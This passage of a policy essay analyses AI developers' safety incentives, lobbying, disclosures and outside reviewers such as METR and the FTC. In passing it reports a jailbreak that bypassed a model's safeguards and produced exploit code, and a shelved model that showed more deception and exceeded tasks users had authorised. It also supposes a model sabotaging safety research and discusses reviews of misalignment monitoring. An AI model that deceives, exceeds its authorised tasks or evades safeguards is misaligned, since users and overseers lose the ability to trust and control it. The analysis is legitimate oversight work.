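In July Anthropic described the technique as a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It also disclosed that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail it had left out of its June statement. By then the company had tested less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and they had found the same vulnerabilities. CyberScoop wrote that "by all accounts" the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

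The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak had produced. But the officials were also worried about what it might produce next. Getting past a safeguard with an easy request doesn't show whether the same method would work for a hard one. Anthropic said none of the jailbreaks it had seen gave users any help specific to Mythos-class models, though at that stage the government had given it only verbal evidence. Publishing the Commerce Department's evaluation of the risks would do more to settle the question than another open letter. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed Anthropic's improved safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

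### Why a developer might withhold a true warning

A safety report can also mislead by leaving out a danger the developer has found. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why the developers with the most to lose might do this more often.

In the model, a laboratory has verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous and must decide whether to publish a warning. A warning helps defenders prepare. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival can take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and may speed up its own research to catch up.

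Let *b* be what the laboratory gains from warning, *k* the cost of preparing the warning, *K* its loss if the rival speeds up, and *x* the probability that the rival does so. The laboratory will warn only if

*k* < *b* − *K* × *x*

An advanced laboratory has a larger *K* because it has a valuable lead to protect. In Ding's main example, *b* is 4, *K* is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for a less advanced one, and *k* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. The advanced laboratory therefore warns only if its cost *k* is below about 2.2, which happens 18% of the time. The less advanced one warns if its cost is below about 3.4, or 28% of the time. If both faced a cost of 3 and had the same evidence of danger, only the less advanced one would warn.

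In this example, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings because at that rate 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, the minimum share that makes a chase worthwhile. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that only about 44% of warnings would come from them, and the chase would no longer be worthwhile. If it never sped up, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and it would want to start.

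Rewarding laboratories for warning can backfire. If the gain from warning rises from 4 to 7, advanced laboratories warn 33% of the time instead of 18%, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and the overall accident risk rises. A confidential channel to defenders works better. When Ding adds one to the original example, the rival speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

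Ding's model has no regulator, but suppose a warning also brings regulation that lowers the laboratory's gain from 4 to 3. Advanced laboratories would then warn about 14% of the time instead of 18%, and less advanced ones 21% instead of 28%. If regulation reduced the gain more for advanced laboratories, as an export control on their best models might, the gap between the two groups could widen.

All these numbers are invented, and Ding does not show that any real developer withheld a warning. The main result also assumes that a rival can still catch up. If the leader were too far ahead, a rival that learned of its progress might give up, and advanced laboratories would then have a reason to disclose it. The model is most useful as a warning against treating silence as good news. A developer that reports no dangerous findings may have found none, or it may have found one and had too much to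 lose by revealing it.

Developers can also avoid creating a record of dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that without a legal duty to document dangers, companies have a "perverse incentive" to suppress such records. The paper quotes a legal guide that warns companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which the carmaker lost partly because of internal documents about risks. A company that follows such advice may have no written record to disclose.

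Under the proposed remedy, governments would first require developers to assess risks, keep records and show them to the authorities, and would then decide whether to limit what the models may do. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that the information might later lead to stricter regulation, but argue that a democracy shouldn't avoid evidence for that reason.

The case rests mainly on evidence from other industries, and frontier developers do publish some embarrassing results. OpenAI reported that expert testers had found six complete universal jailbreaks for one of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, along with 132 cases in which the safeguard failed to block something it should have. A duty to disclose all findings could even make matters worse if companies can choose what to test, because they may test less. A disclosure rule therefore needs to specify some of the tests.

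### Using tests to argue against rules

Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that evaluations can influence regulation even when the results are accurate. Developers present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, but describe the science of testing as too young for binding law. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of California's SB 1047 that the immaturity of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Anthropic's safety policy at the time described evaluations as providing "strong evidence" of what a model can do.

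These claims can both be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company that can revise it next month but not good enough to write into a statute that will last for years. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is not a developer, also thinks the methods are immature. A law can still require a company to follow its own plan without fixing the tests in advance, as SB 53 does.

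The argument becomes suspicious if a developer changes how much it trusts its tests to suit the audience. A developer that releases a model because its tests found no danger can't easily tell legislators that the same tests are too unreliable to trigger a legal duty. Yew and Judge compare the wider system with credit-rating agencies, which had reason to give good ratings to the banks that paid them, though they do not claim that the tests are useless or that developers use them in bad faith. The comparison fits an evaluator that depends on a developer for its fees better than it fits a government institute.

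### Exaggerating danger as marketing

A developer can also gain by exaggerating how dangerous its model is, because a model that can find serious software flaws is valuable to anyone who has to fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the vulnerabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing" in an interview that Ding quotes.

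Altman was criticising a competitor, but he had recently publicised a danger in his own company's model. In February he announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's "first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was more careful in the system card, where it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. On the same day, the company offered $10 million in credits to people who wanted to use its models for cyber defence. The offer may have been a generous response to a real risk, but it was also a good way to find customers.

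A warning can be both true and good for sales, so the best check is whether outsiders can verify it. The vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found are useful evidence because the software's maintainers can confirm them and judge their severity. Outsiders can't test a general statement that a model is too powerful to release. Restricting access also costs a developer some sales, although a limited launch can make customers more eager.

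A developer can have incentives both to exaggerate and to play down the same model's abilities. Customers want to hear that it can work alone for days, but regulators may impose new duties if it can. A reader can compare the product announcement with the safety report and ask the developer to explain any ability that appears only in the announcement.

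## Telling self-interest from belief: the same tests for Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer can profit from a rule and also believe in it. Outsiders can't observe what the leaders of Anthropic or OpenAI believe, but they can ask how likely those leaders would be to take a particular action if they cared only about profit, and how likely if they meant what they say about the dangers of AI. The action is evidence of motive only if the two likelihoods differ.

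Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an opinion, turns this comparison into odds:

odds of belief after the act = odds before it × (chance of the act under belief ÷ chance of the act under self-interest)

Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that a developer believes its own warnings, and thinks the developer would postpone a profitable product 60% of the time if it believed them and 20% of the time if it did not. If the developer does postpone the product, the chance that it believes its warnings rises to 75%. A speech about safety would hardly change the reader's mind, because almost any developer would give one. With a 95% chance of a speech from a developer that believes its warnings and a 90% chance from one that doesn't, the speech raises the chance of belief from 50% to about 51%.

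"Belief" here means that a company's leaders would take a step even if it lost the company money, and "self-interest" means that they would take it only if it paid. Few people act from a single motive, but a legislator who knows which description is closer to the truth can better predict whether a company will keep supporting a rule that turns out to be expensive.

### The four tests

One test is whether the act costs the company money. A company that cares only about profit seldom gives up money for nothing, so an expensive act, which economists call a costly signal, is some evidence of belief. The relevant cost is net of any gain in reputation, staff or customers. Endorsing a bill usually costs little, because one endorsement rarely decides whether the bill passes. If a rule would take 2% off a company worth $1.75 trillion, and the company's support raises the chance that Congress enacts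 it by one percentage point, the expected cost of that support is about $350 million, or 0.02% of the company's value.

One test is whether a proposed rule would bind the company supporting it as well as its rivals. A company worried about the technology would want the rule to cover everyone, while a profit-seeking company would support one that restricted only its competitors. Even a rule written to apply equally can burden some developers less than others, as with transparency requirements that some already meet.

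One test is whether a company's position held when its interests changed. A company acting from self-interest should change its opinions to suit its finances when it grows, falls behind or becomes a regulator's target, while one acting from belief should change them in response to evidence about AI. If a position has never been inconvenient for the company, it is weak evidence of either motive.

One test is whether a company takes the same position before investors, lawmakers and the public. A company that expects its product to be dangerous has reason to tell investors so, even if the warning lowers the share price, whereas one that invents the danger would mention it only to audiences that reward it. Some difference in emphasis is normal, so the most telling cases are those in which a company asks for weaker rules in private than in public.

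A reader who multiplies the results of several tests may count the same evidence more than once. Three unrelated acts, each twice as likely under belief as under self-interest, raise the odds of belief from even to 8 to 1. If a single decision produced all three, they provide little more evidence than one act would, and the odds are nearer 2 to 1.

### What Anthropic asked Congress for

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before allowing them to carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block unsafe models, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

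Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities then convinced him that transparency was no longer enough. This is at least the change one would expect from his earlier position, since he had opposed SB 1047's approach as too prescriptive, too early. But by 2026 Anthropic had also become much richer and could more easily afford compulsory tests, so self-interest could also explain the change.

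Anthropic has since revised its requests twice. The June column below combines Amodei's essay with the company's statement to Congress that month, described in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). Politico obtained the confidential draft bill in October, and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises it. The November proposals come from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

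| | June, in public | October, in a confidential draft | November, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Who can block one | The government, for four kinds of danger | A federal court, if Commerce proves an imminent risk | The government, which could also block training and internal use |
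| State laws | Congress should not override them without a "rigorous" federal law | Federal law would override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed |

The private version was the weakest on testing and blocking. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market.

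A company protecting its business is more likely to ask for less regulation in private than in public. Anthropic's spokesperson denied any such difference, saying the draft represented the framework the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Another, more sympathetic explanation is that Commerce had already switched off Anthropic's best models once, on evidence the company disputed. A company in that position might want a judge involved even if it cared a great deal about safety. The draft was also stricter than the FRONTIER Act in places, including on security and automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, still thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced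 so much state law.

The November essay removed the worst of the criticised provisions. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei adding that obeying a federal law should not protect AI companies from liability. That counts in Anthropic's favour, because such protection would be worth a lot to it.

The improvement is weaker evidence of motive, because a company would have fixed the bill after the backlash whether it had drafted it clumsily or been caught asking for too little. The next draft that Anthropic's lobbyists give lawmakers in private will be better evidence than either public essay.

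### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had accused Anthropic of this before. 虎嗅网's *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, recounts his claim that the company was spreading fear and lobbying for state laws to keep new developers out. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Amodei answered an earlier round of Sacks's accusations with a long statement affirming the company's support for AI start-ups and for American leadership in AI.

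Sacks's theory fits some of the November proposals better than others. One would require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has already begun working with some, so the requirement would burden it less than a rival that hasn't started. This advantage may be temporary, because a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

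The proposed speed limit is much harder to explain as a barrier to start-ups. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next generation. A start-up well behind the frontier would have no such model, while Anthropic, whose own models do a growing share of its research, would lose valuable help. A company interested only in profit would be unlikely to suggest this unless it expected a rival to pull ahead.

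The leaked October draft is also a poor fit for the accusation that Anthropic wants rules that keep competitors out. If evaluators can certify themselves, they will compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit, as the lawyer Charlie Bullock wrote in a post that Hashim cites. Cheap audits don't keep anyone out of a market, so the draft better supports the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wanted weak rules for itself.

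None of this proves that the proposals are sincere, because a company risks little by making a costly proposal that it expects Congress to ignore. These proposals may never become law; Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei also announced a step that Anthropic could take without Congress, which was to postpone pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January.

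The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until it could screen out misuse better. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to safety and security. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei announced all of this in one essay, so these steps are not independent evidence.

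He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of Anthropic's profits arrived six weeks late, and investors wanted a 10% annual return, the company would lose about 1.1% of its value, or $19 billion at its first-day trading price. The real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic would keep selling its existing models and doing research during the delay. It could be larger if a rival used the time to win Anthropic's customers.

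*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much less impressive figure. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the postponement and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate.

Anthropic said it wanted the time for security and alignment work, and the estimate does not measure how much safer that work will make the model, so the low figure does not prove that the delay was for show. The figure matters more because it could mean the delay cost Anthropic less. If the company's commercial progress also slipped by only two or three days, the loss would be roughly $1 billion instead of $19 billion, which would make the delay weaker evidence of belief.

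The same group estimates that the 14-day wait could matter more than the six-week delay. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, so it could easily drop its most consequential commitment.

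Two other facts weaken the training delay as evidence. Anthropic has been short of computing power, and delaying a training run may free chips for paying customers. The company also announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late for the news to lower the price at which it sold them. It may have decided on the delay only after the flotation, so it would be useful to know when it made the decision.

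On balance, the delay is moderate evidence of belief. Anthropic took a commercial risk that its rivals had not taken, even if the likely cost was small for a company of its size.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its S-1 six weeks after Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower development. The filing repeated the alarming parts of the public message, including the possibility of human extinction. It also described how much research the company's models now do. An investor could read that as a promise of faster products, whereas Amodei presents AI that improves AI as a reason to limit the speed of development. Investors and the public were given compatible facts but might draw opposite conclusions about whether the company should go faster.

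Anthropic can support a slowdown of a few months and still pay for the computing it has committed to buy, but a slowdown of several years would test its beliefs much more.

Amodei seems to have been just as gloomy with investors in private. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, says a director proposed a publicity campaign about benefits such as new drugs at a closed meeting. Amodei refused, saying this time the stakes were closer to existential. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. One investor said Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

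This anecdote is better evidence of belief than a public essay, because the audience would have preferred a cheerful answer. But the anecdote is second-hand, and a frightening claim can also advertise a product by persuading customers that it is powerful.

Anthropic has been less consistent when a principle limited its income or funding. The 虎嗅网 essay, which is openly hostile to Amodei's politics, notes that Anthropic once promised not to train on users' conversations and changed this policy in 2025. A memo leaked the same year showed Amodei setting aside doubts about money from Gulf states, writing that a business could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

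*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's positions have consistently shifted towards OpenAI's. If evidence alone had moved them, some should have shifted away from OpenAI's. The June call for binding tests did, which is an important exception.

### OpenAI's support for a slowdown

Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman agreed on X that the industry should pace frontier development, according to 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Posting on X required no sacrifice, and no chief executive would gain much by publicly opposing caution, so Altman would be almost as likely to reply this way out of self-interest as out of belief.

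OpenAI had taken a similar position in July, when it and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough. The statement set no date and committed OpenAI to nothing in the meantime.

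A developer that keeps racing while it asks for a common rule is not necessarily insincere. According to the letter, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so even a frightened developer might act this way. Unfortunately, a developer that only wanted good publicity would do the same.

Self-interest could explain why both Anthropic and OpenAI support a slowdown, but their competitive positions don't show whether it does. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers' spending and annualised revenue during 2026, according to the 虎嗅网 essay on Amodei. A slowdown could help OpenAI catch up, but it could also preserve Anthropic's lead.

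OpenAI did give up something more substantial when it decided not to go public in 2026. Altman said it would be unwise to list while the company's safety and alignment work was unfinished. Anthropic went ahead, and Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

Karpf's comparison is a little unfair. Going public raises money for development, but people familiar with Anthropic's plans argued that it would also bring stricter disclosure and outside scrutiny. A company that feared a disappointing share price would postpone its listing too, whatever reason it gave.

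### OpenAI's shelved model

The strongest evidence that OpenAI acts from belief is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

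OpenAI had already paid to train this model, so withholding it meant giving up sales without recovering most of the expense, whereas Anthropic postponed a training run before paying for it. But OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, roughly two to six weeks after the withheld model was due, and may have reused much of the earlier work.

The decision was also good business. Companies don't want to buy a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and a serious incident could have led to lawsuits or an order like the one against Anthropic. Suppose OpenAI would have shelved such a model 80% of the time if it acted from belief and 50% of the time if it acted from self-interest. The decision would then raise the probability of belief from 50% to only about 62%. It would be stronger evidence of belief if customers would never have noticed the fault, such as a tendency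 to sabotage safety research inside the company.

OpenAI has apparently acted more cautiously since February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on a disputed reading of its safety framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. By then its models had become more dangerous, which would make a sincere developer more careful, and the government had shown that it could restrict a model within days, which would have the same effect on a purely commercial one.

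### OpenAI's policy positions and its president's donations

OpenAI has often supported stricter regulation by bodies that were not about to impose any. Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023, and OpenAI preferred federal rules to SB 1047 in 2024 and supported international pacing in 2026. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules because federal agencies have more expertise. That is a fair reason, but supporting a rule that is years away requires little of a company. OpenAI's signing of the EU's code of practice is a counterexample, because the code applied to a law already in force.

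OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has donated to Leading the Future, a network that favours light regulation. The donations cost him money, but they aren't evidence that he is concerned about safety. A donor who thought light rules were best for everyone would write the same cheque as one who wanted to protect OpenAI's profits. The money is Brockman's, so the donations don't contradict Altman's support for a slowdown. If Brockman shares Altman's view, though, his next donations should go to candidates willing to legislate for a slowdown.

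Amodei's donation to the rival network, Public First, matches what he says in public. But it is equally weak evidence of motive, because Anthropic could benefit if Congress imposed safety rules that the company already met.

The audience test is harder to apply to OpenAI because it has not published an S-1. Anthropic's filing and its leaked bill gave critics far more text to check for contradictions. OpenAI may look more consistent only because outsiders have seen less of what it tells investors and lawmakers in private.

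### When one act serves both money and belief

According to 虎嗅网's September article, Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models cost it a $200 million contract and led to the supply-chain designation. The refusal looks like an act of belief, but it may also have served Anthropic's interests. The article reports that 44 people had left OpenAI for Anthropic and only nine had gone the other way. If even a few valuable researchers stay because of the company's principles, that may offset part of the financial loss.

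Amodei openly relies on this effect in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy those practices. He may be right that this makes the industry safer. But the more effective it is, the less Anthropic loses by behaving responsibly, and the weaker its good behaviour is as evidence of what it would do if behaving responsibly meant losing out.

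Comparing the two companies can help separate self-interest from belief when a single act cannot. Both sell access to closed models and would face many of the same rules, so profit alone should often lead them to the same position. According to The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft and most of the industry in July in signing a letter that urged the administration to protect open-source AI, but Anthropic did not sign. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* attributes the split to conflicting worldviews as well as competing interests. Anthropic depends more on corporate customers, but that difference hardly explains why the two companies' leaders funded opposite sides in an election.

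Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, raises a third possibility, self-deception. A chief executive may come to believe sincerely whatever lets the company keep growing, for example that the world is safer if a careful developer stays in the lead. Such a person would pass any test of honesty and tell investors and senators the same thing. Observers could distinguish this from an independent conviction only when acting on the belief would hurt the company.

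Anthropic may soon face such a test. If a rival releases a much better model before January and Anthropic extends its training delay anyway, self-interest will be a poor explanation. If Anthropic starts training on schedule, outsiders will need to see what its security and alignment teams achieved in the six weeks to tell whether the company finished the work or lost patience.

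## Who judges developers' incentives from outside, and how far to trust them

A few outsiders can see some of the developers' work directly. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and in November OpenAI agreed to admit assessors from four organisations. Scholars, campaigners, investors and officials judge the companies with less access. All of these outsiders can check the companies' statements and test results, which self-interest might distort, but they have interests of their own.

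### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Evaluation groups either run their own tests on models or examine a developer's account of its tests. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers guessed that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher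 risk.

METR agreed with Anthropic but found its report inadequate, so Anthropic can truthfully cite the agreement to investors while a critic truthfully cites the inadequacy to a senator. The reason METR gave matters more than either finding. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, the reassurance lasts only until Anthropic builds a more capable model.

METR's reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody outside the two organisations can check that judgement, but the withheld examples did at least make METR more critical.

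METR described its review as "relatively lightweight". The review relied on the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. That is to Anthropic's credit, though readers can't know how the company would have handled a harsher review.

The review also covered only one section of the report. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in another section, where Anthropic admitted that its filters against bioweapons requests had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

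METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was very low. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR's repeated agreement that risk is low could come from friendliness or from impartial judgement, so its criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning are better evidence of its independence.

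Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

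The October review shows that these ties did not stop METR from publishing serious criticism. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can stop working with METR, while a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. That gives METR a reason to be gentle. METR may also be biased in the other direction, since people who fear AI are more likely than others to work there or donate to it.

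### Scorecards

A scorecard applies the same questions to every company, which makes it harder to select only the facts that suit a conclusion. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an insider-threat programme. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed it had met the indicator by the end of 2024.

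OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a company may have security reasons for keeping quiet. The scoring excluded leaks and press reports, so a company could raise its score by publishing more but could not lose points over a scandal. OpenAI's 83% is therefore good evidence that it documents its practices, but only weak evidence that it keeps its promises.

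Some of the low scores are also a little unfair. Apple signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off, and a company that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues blame the commitments themselves for being vague and for setting the same requirements for very different businesses. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a pledge, explaining what they did to meet each part and whether they would have done it anyway.

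The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgement, because a panel of experts gives each company letter grades. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its planning against existential risk.

The institute organised a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It also chooses the index's questions and experts, so its low grades are less surprising than its high ones. In the latest edition, from summer 2026, its praise for Anthropic's elicitation therefore deserves more weight than its complaint about the company's qualitative thresholds. The overall grade is the least useful part of the index, because a company with an A for transparency and an F for security might average a C, and a reader worried about stolen weights would learn almost nothing from that.

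### Watchdogs, scholars and analysts

Money-in-politics watchdogs work mainly from public filings, so anyone can check their totals, but they can't see who gave to groups that hide their donors. Their interpretations reflect their aims. Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending, and it describes AI companies' donations as one "influence operation" that drowns out ordinary voters. Adding all the money together makes sense for an argument about money in politics, but it is less helpful for judging a developer's stance because the two main AI networks want opposite rules.

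Campaigners and commentators can also choose which facts to count. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine of Anthropic's actions that troubled him, including its spending on automated research and a letter to Congress, later withdrawn, that blamed hacking by Claude on a "misconfiguration". Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strong biological safeguards, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's nine items better. Mowshowitz thinks the measures on Amodei's list did cost Anthropic a lot, but that other considerations forced it to take several of them. Both lists can be accurate and still give opposite impressions, so it helps to decide what would count as good or bad behaviour before reading either.

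Academics usually publish their methods, which makes their mistakes easier to find, but they work slowly. The evidence in the White House study is now almost two years old. Academics may also depend on developers for funding, data or their next job. Readers of Dean Ball's later work, for example, should know that he moved to OpenAI, though the move doesn't discredit his earlier proposal for private governance.

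Financial analysts read company filings closely and can lose clients if their forecasts are poor, but their employers may earn fees from the companies they cover. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, found that newly listed shares did worse when recommended by the bank that had sold them than when recommended by an unaffiliated broker. Praise for Anthropic may therefore deserve less trust if it comes from an analyst at a bank that helped the company go public. Analysts also measure danger to shareholders, so an accurate valuation would ignore any harm to the public that the developer would not have to pay for.

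### Former employees

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports (2026).

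Insiders hear about arguments and shortcuts that nobody writes down. Robinson's job makes his criticism especially relevant to anyone who relies on OpenAI's safety reports. But outsiders can't check a judgement as broad as "broken" without knowing which decisions he had in mind. OpenAI's answer is just as general, although it did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks earlier, which is one example of slowing down.

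Public resignations are also a selective sample. Satisfied employees seldom announce that they are staying, and unhappy ones may keep quiet to protect friendships, shares or future jobs. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the provision after it became public and said it had never enforced it. An employee who gives up money to speak is more credible than one who leaves for a competitor, but either may have seen only part of the company.

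A company's account of why someone left is a poor substitute for the person's own. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, discusses a television interview with Amodei. The interviewer asked whether AI could kill everyone, and Amodei insisted that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this account almost immediately.

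### Government agencies

A government agency can demand evidence that a company might not volunteer. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

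The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can ask whether a developer misled customers about safety. But a developer that honestly described a dangerous model might have deceived nobody. Like SB 53, such an inquiry could encourage companies to promise less. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

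Officials have political interests too. The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and the same administration had already fought Anthropic over military contracts and export controls. The inquiry also extends to OpenAI and other companies, which makes it look less like retaliation but doesn't rule that out. A subpoena is not a finding of guilt, and the evidence the FTC gathers will be much more useful if the agency publishes it or has to defend it in court.

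### Trading independence for access

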